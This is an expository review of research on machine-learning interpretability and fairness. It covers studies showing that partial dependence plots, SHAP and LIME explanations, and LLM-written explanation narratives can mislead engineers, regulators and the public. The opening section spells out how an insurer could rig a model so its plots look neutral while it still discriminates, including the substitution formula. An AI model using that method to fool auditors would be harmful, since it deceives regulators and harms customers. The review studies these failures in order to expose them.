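A company that has to show its model to a regulator may want to hide bias, which nobody in these experiments was trying to do. In the United States, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners recommends that insurers who set prices with tree-based models provide plots of how each input relates to the prediction. Partial dependence plots are a common choice. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) showed how to make such a plot look neutral while the model still discriminates. A journal published the work in 2025 as *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Interpretability*.

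At age 20, for instance, the curve shows the average prediction after the plotting tool has changed every customer's age to 20. Some of those customers have been driving for 40 years, so the average includes predictions for people who can't exist. An insurer can therefore move the curve by altering the model's predictions for these impossible customers only, without changing what real customers pay.

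The method has three steps. The insurer first trains a classifier, c, to distinguish real records from artificial ones in which every feature has a random value. It then keeps the original prediction, f, wherever a record looks real (c = 0). Where a record looks artificial (c = 1), the model gives a substitute prediction, g:

new prediction = (1 − c) × f + c × g

The insurer chooses g at each age so that the average comes out at the target. If λ is the share of records at that age which look artificial, and ρ is the average original prediction for the rest, then

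g = [target − (1 − λ) × ρ] / λ

With invented numbers, suppose the insurer wants a flat curve at 0.12 claims a year.

| | Age set to 20 | Age set to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of records that look artificial (λ) | 50% | 20% |
| Average prediction for realistic records (ρ) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Substitute prediction for artificial records (g) | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Height of the curve | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The model still predicts twice as many claims for realistic 20-year-olds as for realistic 50-year-olds. The plot shows no effect of age at all.

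Xin and colleagues tried this attack on 99,918 French motor policies, with a model that predicted the number of claims from 14 features. Age had a correlation of 0.92 with another feature, so there were many impossible combinations. They flattened the curves for the driver's age and the vehicle's value in the same model. They did the same for age and race in the COMPAS data, where the sample was much smaller and the correlations were weaker. In both cases, if the classifier labels more records as artificial, the attacker gets closer control of the curve but changes more predictions for real people.

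The manipulation did not require strong correlations between features. In a simulation with six features, each pair had a correlation of only 0.3, which is hard to see in a scatter plot. The altered model kept about 92% of the original predictions. The researchers aimed for a flat line for a feature that mattered and a rising line for one that had no influence. They roughly got both, though the new curves were somewhat bent.

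The idea goes back to attacks on LIME and SHAP in 2020, when Slack and colleagues built a model that recognised the altered copies of records these methods feed it and behaved well only on them. LIME's copies can be easy to recognise. If it shifts ages at random, for instance, it may produce a fractional age when every real record has a whole number. Xin and colleagues avoided such giveaways by using only values that occur in the data.

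In the COMPAS data, a regulator could expose the manipulation by plotting a separate curve for every person instead of the average, but only if all the curves were shown. Showing the 10th and 90th percentiles instead revealed much less. A regulator who could read the code would presumably find the substitution at once, but the researchers assume that regulators aren't allowed to read it. The attack also fails if the feature is independent of all the others, and the substitute predictions may be nonsensical, such as a negative number of claims.

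Deliberate deception is less of a worry when engineers examine their own models, but partial dependence plots can still mislead them. If a feature raises the score for women and lowers it for men, the effects can cancel out and leave a flat line. The plots also cover only features that the model receives, so if a model discriminates by ethnicity through postcodes, there is no ethnicity curve to inspect. A generalised additive model largely avoids the cancellation problem because its partial dependence plot is the model's own curve, apart from a constant, so averaging doesn't hide how the model behaves. This supports Rudin's preference for glass-box models, which Xin and colleagues recommend wherever opaque models bring no substantial gain.

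They also advise against using partial dependence plots to show that a model is fair. In a 2026 article for business readers, Huang and Hooker use the term "interpretability arbitrage" for cases where the plots satisfy the people in charge of oversight but the decisions stay the same. They recommend examining the model's outputs for real groups of customers. Such checks also need careful design. The Actuaries Institute, an Australian professional body, reports research in which standard regulatory audits flagged none of 34 car insurers in Illinois for proxy discrimination. Corrected methods flagged all 34 and found that 16 exceeded the threshold for substantive discrimination.

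### Explanations that are worse for some groups

An explanation can be accurate on average and still be poor for a minority. Suppose an explanation agrees with the model in 95% of cases for 900 people in a majority group, but in only 50% of cases for 100 people in a minority. Overall it agrees in 90.5% of cases, but an engineer investigating bias would need to rely on it for the minority, where it is no better than a coin toss.

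Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, cite research that found explanations were systematically worse for demographic minorities. They survey more than 300 publications and argue that fair explanations are separate from fair outcomes. In their hypothetical example, a bank approves two loan applicants who differ only in their social group, but its model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. This model would pass a test of outcomes. Explanations could in principle reveal the difference, but they argue that post hoc methods can't certify that a model reasons about both groups in the same way.

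Companies increasingly use language models to turn SHAP values into readable text, which adds another step at which explanations can go wrong. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested whether this text is equally good for everyone. They trained predictive models on data about credit, employment, schooling and law students, leaving out protected attributes. From each dataset, they picked 100 people who had received an unfavourable prediction. Five language models then wrote an explanation for each person, based on the three features with the largest SHAP values and the person's profile. One version of the profile included the person's true protected attributes, another left them out, and a third changed one of them.

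The language models differed widely in how often they correctly stated whether a feature had helped or hurt the person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 98.6% of the time, GPT-4.1 94.4%, and the small GPT-4o mini 71.2%. In 86% of the errors, the model gave a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call the typical mistake a plausible falsehood, because it matches what people would expect but contradicts the SHAP values.

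Such errors can fall unequally on social groups even if a person's group has no effect on the language model's output. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience always counted in a person's favour. GPT-4o mini's text gave the opposite direction in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it treated more experience as better. About 53% of the women had this much experience but only 26% of the men, so the text got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men. The text about young employees had the same problem, and changing their stated age made almost no difference, which shows that the error came from their experience.

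This matters for engineers because the missing facts are the surprising ones, like the asthma rule. In the German credit data, a "critical" credit history sometimes improved a person's score, which an engineer should investigate. GPT-4o mini never described this or two similar features correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so in 80% to 94% of cases. An engineer who read only GPT-4o mini's text would see nothing unusual.

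Some differences remained with better models. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the race of law school applicants, 38% of its explanations for non-white applicants and 12% of those for white applicants included a statement that protected attributes had played no part. The statement was accurate but took up room in a text limited to 250 words. Explanations for non-white applicants covered 14.7% of the less important features when race was disclosed and 28.0% when it was withheld. In the school data, GPT-4.1 wrote less positively about boys than about girls, and the difference disappeared when it was not given their sex.

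When Van den Bulck and colleagues withheld the protected attributes, the two most accurate models showed no significant differences between groups, though with only 100 people per dataset the study could have missed small differences. Engineers can reduce the problem further by reading the SHAP values directly. The study did not examine how readers respond to the text, so nobody knows whether the gaps it found would change anyone's judgement of a model.

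### Where an engineer's work differs from the tests

Researchers testing a tool choose which cases to explain, but in practice the engineer chooses. In their unknown-signal comparison, Adebayo and colleagues assume that the engineer sees only clean images. But the tag was on the pre-puberty images used for training, and an engineer who looked through those would probably notice it, with or without an explanation. Someone who received the model without its training data couldn't find the tag that way. How often an explanation helps therefore depends on which images engineers have and which they examine, and the comparison holds both fixed.

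Unlike a model's own engineers, the 200 participants were also judging a stranger's dog classifier and had no stake in it. An engineer can test a suspicion, for example by removing the tag from some images and seeing whether the predictions change. That takes a few minutes, so an explanation that only makes the engineer slightly wary could be enough to prompt it. But engineers who have spent months on a model have reasons to want it to pass.

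*Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* (Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson, 2021) reviewed four ways of explaining models of the COMPAS data, including LIME and the coefficients of a logistic regression. None had a feature for examining the effect of protected attributes, so an engineer would have had to run a separate outcome test. The paper's checklist recorded which features existed in 2021, not how well they worked. None of the tool tests recorded whether engineers run that separate test, and none required anyone to repair a model.

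## Experiments with data scientists looking for faults

One of the earliest experiments with people trained in machine learning found that explanations helped. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME and tested whether it could help graduate students catch a bad classifier. They used just 20 photographs to train the classifier to tell wolves from huskies, choosing them so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

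The 27 students had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were right, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf, and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

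| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students understood the fault better and trusted the classifier less, as supporters of transparency would predict. But no separate group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and some students might have realized on a second look that the classifier was relying on snow. Its two mistakes strongly hinted at this, and 12 students had noticed before they saw any explanations. The students also judged only a bad classifier, so explanations that made them distrust any classifier would have looked just as successful. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a later wolf-and-husky test that added a group without explanations and a group with uninformative ones, but its participants were crowd workers.

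Ribeiro and colleagues also had people repair a model that sorted texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. The model relied partly on message headers and authors' names. It was right 94% of the time on test data from the same source, but only 57% of the time on web pages collected separately. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning looked at ten explanations and struck out words they thought shouldn't matter, and the researchers retrained the model without those words. Three rounds of this took about 11 minutes in total, and the model then did much better on the web pages. The experiment had no comparison group that struck out words without seeing explanations, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. The words were also easier to recognise as irrelevant than a career gap in a hiring model would be.

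### Testers with a good model to compare

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) showed participants a sound model as well as faulty ones. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom had some machine learning experience. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells models for recognising dog breeds. They looked at photographs, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale.

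Three of the tests involved plainly wrong predictions. In one, the researchers had trained the model on random labels. Participants rejected these models and mostly gave the predictions, not the maps, as their reason.

The more interesting fault was a spurious correlation. The researchers had trained a model on photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as blue sky for chihuahuas. The test photographs had these backgrounds too, so the predictions were presumably little help in finding the fault.

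| Average rating | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient maps | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated-gradient maps | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues stress that participants relied mainly on predictions and did not reject the background model outright. But when shown plain gradients or SmoothGrad maps, participants rated it far below the sound model, and most said the maps had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. So people did use the maps when the predictions looked fine. This matters for social bias because a model can be unfair to a group without any single prediction looking odd.

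But the benefit depended on the method. With integrated gradients, participants rated the background model slightly higher than the sound one. Every participant saw some kind of map, so the experiment can't show what people would have concluded without one. In the team's 2022 study of 200 people, which did include a group without explanations, SmoothGrad made people only a little more cautious.

### Eleven data scientists and six problems

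Anyone can see that snow isn't part of a wolf, but models that decide about people mostly use tables of facts, in which faults are harder to recognise. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists look for faults in such a table. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their work, then built six of these problems into an exercise.

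The data came from the 1994 US census, and the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000. Eleven people from the company, including data scientists, researchers and interns, each received the data, a trained model and a short tutorial. Six had a glass-box model (a generalised additive model), and five had SHAP plots of a model made of many decision trees. The models were about equally accurate.

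| Problem | How the researchers built it in | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Gave 10% of the high earners the average age, 38, which made predictions spike at 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work after an adjustment for inflation | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Listed federal workers under three names, such as "Federal Employee" and "Federal Worker" | 1 of 11 |
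| Redundant features | Included education twice, as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Too few cases to learn from | Asked for improvements based on explanations of 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, according to the paper, though its own counts give a slightly higher average. Even that overstates how well they did, because the researchers counted any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing, and asked almost directly about the outdated data. Participants had 44 chances in total to notice the four problems hidden in the data, and did so 11 times.

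Participants were nevertheless confident. On average, they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 and the reasonableness of the explanations at 5.0. One noticed the spike at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another did not fully understand SHAP but reasoned that a publicly available tool must be doing something right. Two others, by contrast, made little use of the tools. One of them grew sceptical after failing to work out how SHAP calculated its scores, and wanted to check every answer.

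### Scrambled plots

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with some experience of machine learning, using the same data, models and tools. Participants saw the plots and the results of common commands, but could not explore the data themselves. For 97 of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important.

People who saw scrambled plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, whichever tool they had. But they did not rate it significantly less ready for deployment, and they were no more likely to voice suspicions about it. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model on the "ready" side of the scale.

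Users of the glass-box tool read the plots more accurately than SHAP users, found the work less demanding and were more confident that they understood what they saw. They also doubted the model more than SHAP users did when the plots were scrambled. This supports Rudin's preference for glass-box models, although the two packages draw their plots differently, which could account for some of the gap.

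Few participants understood the plots in any depth. When the researchers asked what the score axis represented, at most 5.6% described it accurately for any type of plot, and around half had no correct idea. When asked how they would use the plots at work, some mentioned automatic checks for social bias in the data or for unfair outcomes, which neither tool performs. An engineer who believes the tools run these checks has a reason to skip testing outcomes by group.

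A few comments dealt with social bias directly. One participant with ordinary SHAP plots found the top features reasonable and judged that the model was not "very much impacted by ethnicity or gender bias". A ranking of features can't establish that, because occupation or marital status may act as a proxy. The participant also approved of a higher score for widowed people, reasoning that they may have inherited money.

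Another participant with the same plots saw marital status at the top and asked whether a lender should approve married people and refuse single ones. A third participant had been given scrambled plots and still found them sensible: "white race indicates high income which makes actual sense". This may be true of American incomes in 1994, but the participant was reassured by a pattern that should have been a warning to anyone checking a model for bias.

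### Were the tools to blame?

Kaur and colleagues conclude that data scientists over-trust and misuse these tools. The comments are good evidence of misuse, but weaker evidence that the tools made anyone check less, because every participant had one. Without plots, the eleven might have listed the job categories and spotted the duplicates, or they might have found even less.

The confidence ratings don't settle this either, because participants rated how well they understood the plots, not how sure they were that the data contained no faults. In the survey, people who read the plots more accurately also tended to be more confident (a correlation of 0.49), so their confidence was not simply misplaced.

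Many participants justified their willingness to deploy the model by citing its performance figures and their own experience, and hardly mentioned the explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* proposes that experts who find explanations useful, rightly or wrongly, become more confident about releasing a model. In the survey, people who thought the explanations reasonable gave higher deployment ratings, which is consistent with this proposal. But they may have accepted the explanations more readily because they already liked the model.

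Experience helped somewhat. Participants who had used machine learning for longer rated the model as less ready, and so did those who read the plots more accurately. The relationships were weak, and Kaur and colleagues had not planned these analyses in advance. There were exceptions. One participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no warning signs in scrambled plots.

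Most of the planted faults were mistakes in preparing data, which is another reason not to draw firm conclusions about social bias from the results. The fault most like a proxy problem was the duplicated education feature, which could make each version look less important than education really was. A plot could understate the importance of sex in the same way if another input closely tracked it. Only three of the eleven participants noticed the education problem, even though they had no reason to feel awkward about raising it.

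### Practitioners with and without ready-made explanations

In *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024), Kaur and colleagues added the missing comparison. They recruited 119 practitioners through social media, messaging platforms and mailing lists, and gave them the same census data, with the spike at 38 and the duplicated education feature. One group had static plots from a glass-box model, and another had static plots from SHAP. Two more groups had interactive dashboards, one using Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and the other Google's What-If Tool. Participants in a control group had an ordinary programming notebook and had to make any plots themselves.

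Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions, such as which feature to remove, why the model had misclassified a person, and what change would turn a prediction of low income into one of high income. Each question had two correct options, two wrong ones designed to be tempting, and one wrong one that was not. The split of wrong answers below follows from the paper's counts.

| | Control | Glass-box plots | SHAP plots | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
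|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 24 | 25 | 22 | 23 |
| Correct answers | 59% | 44% | 42% | 41% | 42% |
| Tempting wrong answers | 35% | 46% | 38% | 45% | 42% |
| Other wrong answers | 6% | 10% | 19% | 15% | 17% |
| Average time, minutes | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Hints used, of five | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

The control group got about 17 percentage points more answers right and took four to six times as long. This is strong evidence that ready-made explanations can lead practitioners to do less work and understand a model less well. The dashboards didn't help, although the researchers had hoped they would. Participants found them tiring, and one complained of too many colours, words and toggles.

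The reason for this effect is less clear. Kaur and colleagues argue that people satisfice, settling for the first plausible answer. That fits the glass-box group fairly well, because its members mostly avoided the wrong answers that weren't tempting, but it fits the SHAP group badly. The SHAP group's results were almost exactly what random guessing would produce: 40% right answers, 40% tempting wrong answers and 20% other wrong answers. Some of them may have been guessing. Everybody received the same $25 gift card however well they did, so they had less reason to get the answers right than an engineer responsible for a model would. Kaur and colleagues accept that paying for accuracy might have improved performance.

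The control group also had access to explanations. Its members had code for ranking the features, a link to a tool that explains single predictions, and hints, one of which contained a plot explaining a prediction. They used about three hints each. So the experiment compares explanations that appear automatically with explanations that people have to seek out. The hints can't account for the whole difference, because dashboard users opened just as many and did no better. The control group also read more documentation and wrote more code, which Kaur and colleagues think kept its members engaged.

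The control group was also more cautious about using the model in practice. Across all 119 participants, those who answered more accurately tended to be less confident, the reverse of the 2020 survey's result for reading plots. The correlation was weak (−0.25), and part of it probably comes from combining the groups, because the control group was both more accurate and less confident.

Experience helped little this time. Practitioners who had spent more hours with such tools were slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer that looked most obvious on the plot, but they settled for good-enough answers as much as anyone else.

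None of the five questions concerned social bias. The What-If Tool has a tab for measuring fairness, but participants could answer all five questions without opening it. The experiment shows that ready-made explanations can make people worse at understanding a model. It did not test whether the same people would skip checking the model's outcomes by group, or whether an explanation would help them find the cause of a gap that such a check had revealed.

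### Repeats with working engineers

Few researchers have repeated these experiments with working engineers. The closest repeat is a master's thesis by Baghele (2021), *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*. Baghele gave ten data scientists in banking a version of the 2020 exercise, using data on applicants for home equity credit. Half used a glass-box model and half used SHAP.

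Nine of the ten noticed the spike caused by missing values, compared with four of eleven in the original. They did no better on the other faults hidden in the data. One noticed the duplicate categories, two the redundant features and one the arbitrary categories. But they were much less willing to release the model, rating their likelihood of deploying it at 2.85 out of 7. They said its accuracy was too low, they couldn't see how the features were correlated, or the explanations were unclear. Nobody trusted a tool because it was popular, and four wanted to ask colleagues on the business side whether the model's behaviour made sense.

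Baghele found little over-reliance on the tools. More often, participants noticed something odd and didn't pursue it. One called a jump in a curve interesting, wondered aloud why it happened, and then gave the explanation the highest score for reasonableness. Baghele calls this disuse, but an engineer who did this at work would release the same faulty model as one who trusted the plot completely.

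One SHAP user spotted a possible proxy for a protected attribute. The model relied on how long a customer's accounts had been open, which the participant said was also a "proxy just for the age of the client". The participant thought this was reasonable, explaining that older people have more money and so are a lower risk. The explanation had helped a data scientist find a way the model might disadvantage young applicants. But the data scientist saw a sensible feature where someone else might have seen age discrimination, and the plot could not show which view was right.

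The thesis had ten participants and no control group working without a tool, so it can't overturn the original findings, but it does suggest that those findings depend on the setting. Data scientists at a bank may be accustomed to justifying their models to others, and these participants were looking at the sort of data they handle at work.

More recent studies are mostly small or involve people other than data scientists. *FINCH* (2025) asked five machine-learning experts to try a new explanation tool on diabetes data and rate how satisfying its explanations were. Those ratings don't show whether the experts would catch a fault. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) comes closer to engineers' work. In six sessions, computer science graduate students marked which of an image model's concepts were spurious, as a first step towards repairing it. *Policy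 alone is probably not the solution* (2025), which studied how developers write explanations for users, relied on graduate students because professional engineers are hard to recruit in large numbers.

Two studies from 2026 tested people who use models or are affected by them. One of them, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, found that explanations consistently raised analysts' confidence without improving their performance, as critics of transparency expect, but these analysts had no model of their own to repair.

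In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers to look for social bias in an algorithm that suggests vacancies. They gave participants a dashboard built around measures of fairness, such as how often the algorithm suggested vacancies to each group, instead of an explanation of how it matched people to jobs. The researchers had planted biases involving age, gender and language. Most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, although none had a technical role. They did so without understanding the measures very well. Their median score on a test of how the dashboard worked was 40% before the tasks and 43% afterwards.

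## Experiments with the public judging biased models

Researchers can recruit thousands of members of the public online, whereas Kaur and colleagues' first exercise with data scientists had eleven participants. With samples that large, they can detect small differences between people who see a model's workings and people who don't. Researchers have also tested social bias directly, by showing people a discriminatory model and counting how many object. These participants can't repair a model, and most know little about machine learning, but an engineer could make some of the same mistakes, such as overlooking an odd case on a crowded screen. Other mistakes happen because the explanation leaves out a fact that any reader would need.

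### Apartment prices with the coefficients shown or hidden

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear model. Some of them could see how it worked:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

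Others got the same predictions without the formula. In the first three experiments, the researchers also gave some people a version with eight features instead of two.

Most of the apartments were ordinary, but the important one was an invented one-bedroom with three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model priced it at about $1.5 million, but would have priced it at about $800,000 with one bathroom. People who noticed the odd layout should have estimated a price well below the model's, and the researchers measured how far below it they went.

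The last column below shows how much less people corrected the price when they could see the coefficients. These differences are calculated from the paper's test statistics and given in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

| Experiment | People | Set-up | Shortfall in correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US average | 0.34 |
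| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | Two-feature model only | 0.37 |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | 0.00 (not significant) |

Seeing the coefficients made people worse at correcting a large error, but the effect was fairly small and depended on the set-up. This doesn't look like general over-trust, because on ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model with its formula hidden, although following it more closely would have improved their estimates. People who saw the formula reported slightly more confidence in the model in the first experiment, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but not in the second.

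Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment. The first two experiments had another possible explanation, because participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price. Those who could see the formula guessed accurately, so they already had a price in mind that was far too high, while the others guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout. In the fourth experiment, participants didn't have to guess, and those who saw the formula still did worse, so distraction is the more likely explanation.

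The warning in the fourth experiment was a red message asking people to consider the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. It improved estimates overall, and for the 726-square-foot apartment it removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. For a more unusual apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the disadvantage fell from about 0.35 to 0.16 and was no longer statistically significant. The researchers analysed people with and without the warning separately, so the evidence that warnings help is stronger than the evidence that they remove the harm completely. They suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases so that the warning could be automatic.

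The same coefficients had helped the researchers. They could see from the formula that the model put an unreasonable value on bathrooms, so they chose apartments with too many of them, and they note that this would have been harder with an opaque model. Like engineers, they were looking for inputs on which the model would fail, while the participants were judging one apartment after another.

### Accurate details that hide discrimination

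Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested whether people would object to a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam, the US licensing exam for lawyers, and that everyone else would pass. They built the model from the records of 20,000 candidates in the 1990s. Because nearly all of them had passed, the model was right 93.7% of the time. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been slightly more accurate, at 94.8%.

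Each of the 83 participants judged whether eight candidates would pass. Everyone saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. One group also saw figures for the model's accuracy. Another group saw those figures, charts comparing the candidate with others in the data, and short profiles of three similar candidates. These short profiles gave real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which made it harder to notice that the model predicted every Black man would fail. All the information was accurate, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and sex.

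People with the most detail agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups, a difference of about one candidate in eight. They also over-trusted the model more, with 89.3% of their mistakes coming from following it, compared with 75.3% in the other groups. They reported more trust in the model than people with the least detail did.

The evidence that people given more detail noticed less bias is weaker. In written answers, 12 of the 28 people with the least detail mentioned a problem with race or gender. Fewer did in the other two groups, but Correll and colleagues report no statistical test of the difference. Ratings of the model's gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between groups. Ratings of its fairness across races did, averaging 3.9 out of 7 among people with the least detail and 4.8 in each of the other groups. Nobody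 fully worked out how the model made its predictions.

Almost none of the added material explained the model the way SHAP or a set of coefficients would. A list of the model's two inputs would have shown at once that the model was bad. The experiment is good evidence that padding can make a bad model look respectable, but much weaker evidence about what happens when people see how a model works.

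### When a clearer explanation lowers trust

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed people how a biased model worked and found that those who understood it better trusted it less. Most of the 818 participants were beginners in machine learning or knew nothing about it. The model recommended whether to give people loans, based on their age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. In a test set, it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. One of the seven cases participants saw compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex but got opposite recommendations.

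In the first part of the study, 438 people each saw one of six displays made with five explanation tools, including SHAP and LIME. Some displays showed directly how much each feature affected the prediction and in which direction. Others required people to infer this, for example from curves showing how the prediction would change if one feature were different. People understood the explicit displays much better, with an average comprehension score of about 39, compared with about 23 for the others.

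Comprehension and trust had a modest negative correlation (−0.28). People who understood more perceived more bias, and people who perceived more bias trusted the model less. Comprehension was not significantly related to trust after the researchers controlled for perceived bias. Because this part of the study shows only correlations, Kaufman and colleagues then ran three experiments in which they changed one thing at a time. The effects below are again in standard deviations.

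| What changed | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values added to a display that had only implied them | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| A fairer model in place of the biased one, with the same kind of display | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| A more complicated display of the same biased model, in place of a simpler one | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The second row shows that people with a clear display could tell the fairer model from the biased one and adjusted their trust to match, which is encouraging for supporters of transparency. In the third row, however, extra plots made the same biased model seem fairer and more trustworthy while hardly affecting people's comprehension scores. The researchers altered only the display, whereas an insurer using the manipulated partial dependence plots described earlier has to alter the model.

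These findings are compatible with those of Correll and colleagues, who varied the amount of irrelevant detail and never showed anyone what the model was using. Kaufman and colleagues mostly varied how easily people could see what the model was doing, and they always listed sex among the inputs. Information should raise suspicion when it makes the unfair part of a model easier to see, and lower it when it draws attention elsewhere. The more complicated display in the third experiment links the two studies most closely, because it added material without adding much understanding and had the same effect on trust as the bar exam charts.

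There are several reasons for caution about the loan study. Every participant saw an explanation, so the study can't show whether an explanation is better than none. It measured trust with a questionnaire, not by how often people followed the model. Some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age, so they may have been reacting to the word "sex" more than to how sex affected the loans. The display also mattered less than people's own interests or opinions. They trusted the model far more (by 1.26 standard deviations) if they expected it to give them a loan or agreed that it should refuse them one.

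### Sex as an input, or a women's college as a proxy

Many lenders can't legally use sex as an input, so any bias is more likely to come through a proxy, meaning another input that is correlated with sex. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared direct and proxy bias in a study of 350 people. Participants predicted whether applicants for small loans would repay on time, with advice from a biased model. The researchers took real loan records and assigned each borrower a sex so that women repaid late more often than men. For some participants, the model used the assigned sex directly. For others, it used the applicant's college, and some of the colleges were women's colleges.

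In each of two rounds, people judged ten applicants. The model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time, which fails the four-fifths rule. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each input had counted for or against the applicant. Between the rounds, the researchers told everyone that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. They also told some of the people in the college condition which colleges had mostly women students.

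The table shows changes in people's ratings of the model's fairness, on a five-point scale, and in the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates in people's own decisions. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and an asterisk marks a significant change.

| | Fairness rating | Acceptance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| **Sex shown as an input** | | |
| Explanation, before any disclosure | −0.89* | −0.13* |
| Bias disclosed to people with explanations | −0.01 | +0.09 |
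| Explanation and disclosure, against neither | −1.01* | +0.01 |
| **College shown as an input** | | |
| Explanation, before any disclosure | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| Bias and women's colleges disclosed to people with explanations | −0.66* | +0.16* |
| Explanation and full disclosure, against neither | −0.46* | +0.03 |

Explanations helped people recognise the model's unfairness when the chart showed sex, but not when the bias came through college, as one would expect if people recognise only what they can see. Surprisingly, explanations also lowered the share of women people accepted, by 13 percentage points when sex was shown and 7 points when college was, with no significant change for men. So when sex was shown, people with explanations were more likely to call the model unfair, yet they followed its bias more closely.

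Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people justify the model's advice, and participants' comments give this some support. In the college condition, people who saw explanations described women's colleges as bad and mixed ones as good. People without explanations relied on their own impressions, and one dismissed a mixed college as not very prestigious. But explanations also led some people to resist the advice. Participants who could see that a woman's sex had counted against her often wrote that they were trying to ignore it, and those who mentioned it tended not to predict that she would be late.

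Explanations also made people's predictions more accurate, by about four percentage points when sex was shown and two when college was shown, because the researchers had built the bias into both the outcomes and the model. If women in the data really are late more often, someone who turns down more women will be right more often. An engineer who judged the explanations by accuracy alone would conclude that they had worked.

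Disclosure had a better effect on decisions, at least for people who also had explanations. In the college condition, full disclosure raised their acceptance of women by 10 points. Disclosing only that the model was biased, without naming the women's colleges, raised it by 7. For people without explanations, full disclosure made the model seem less fair but did not significantly change the acceptance ratio. Everyone learned about the bias before the second round, so there was no comparison group to measure how much people would have changed through practice alone.

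However, disclosure mostly offset the effect of explanations. Goyal and colleagues found that the acceptance ratio in every condition was almost the same for people who had both as for people who had neither. Having both made people more aware of bias but did not make their decisions fairer. Goyal and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment on rental housing by Wang, Liang and Yin, in which explanations of a biased model led people to make less fair decisions even after they stopped seeing the model's advice.

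### Showing outcomes by group instead

Perhaps people would do better if they could skip the model's logic and look at how its decisions affect different groups. Verheyden and colleagues tested a hiring dashboard that takes this approach. It combines four fairness measures into an overall score for each group and displays the three groups that fare worst, so a user has to do little more than find the right part of the screen.

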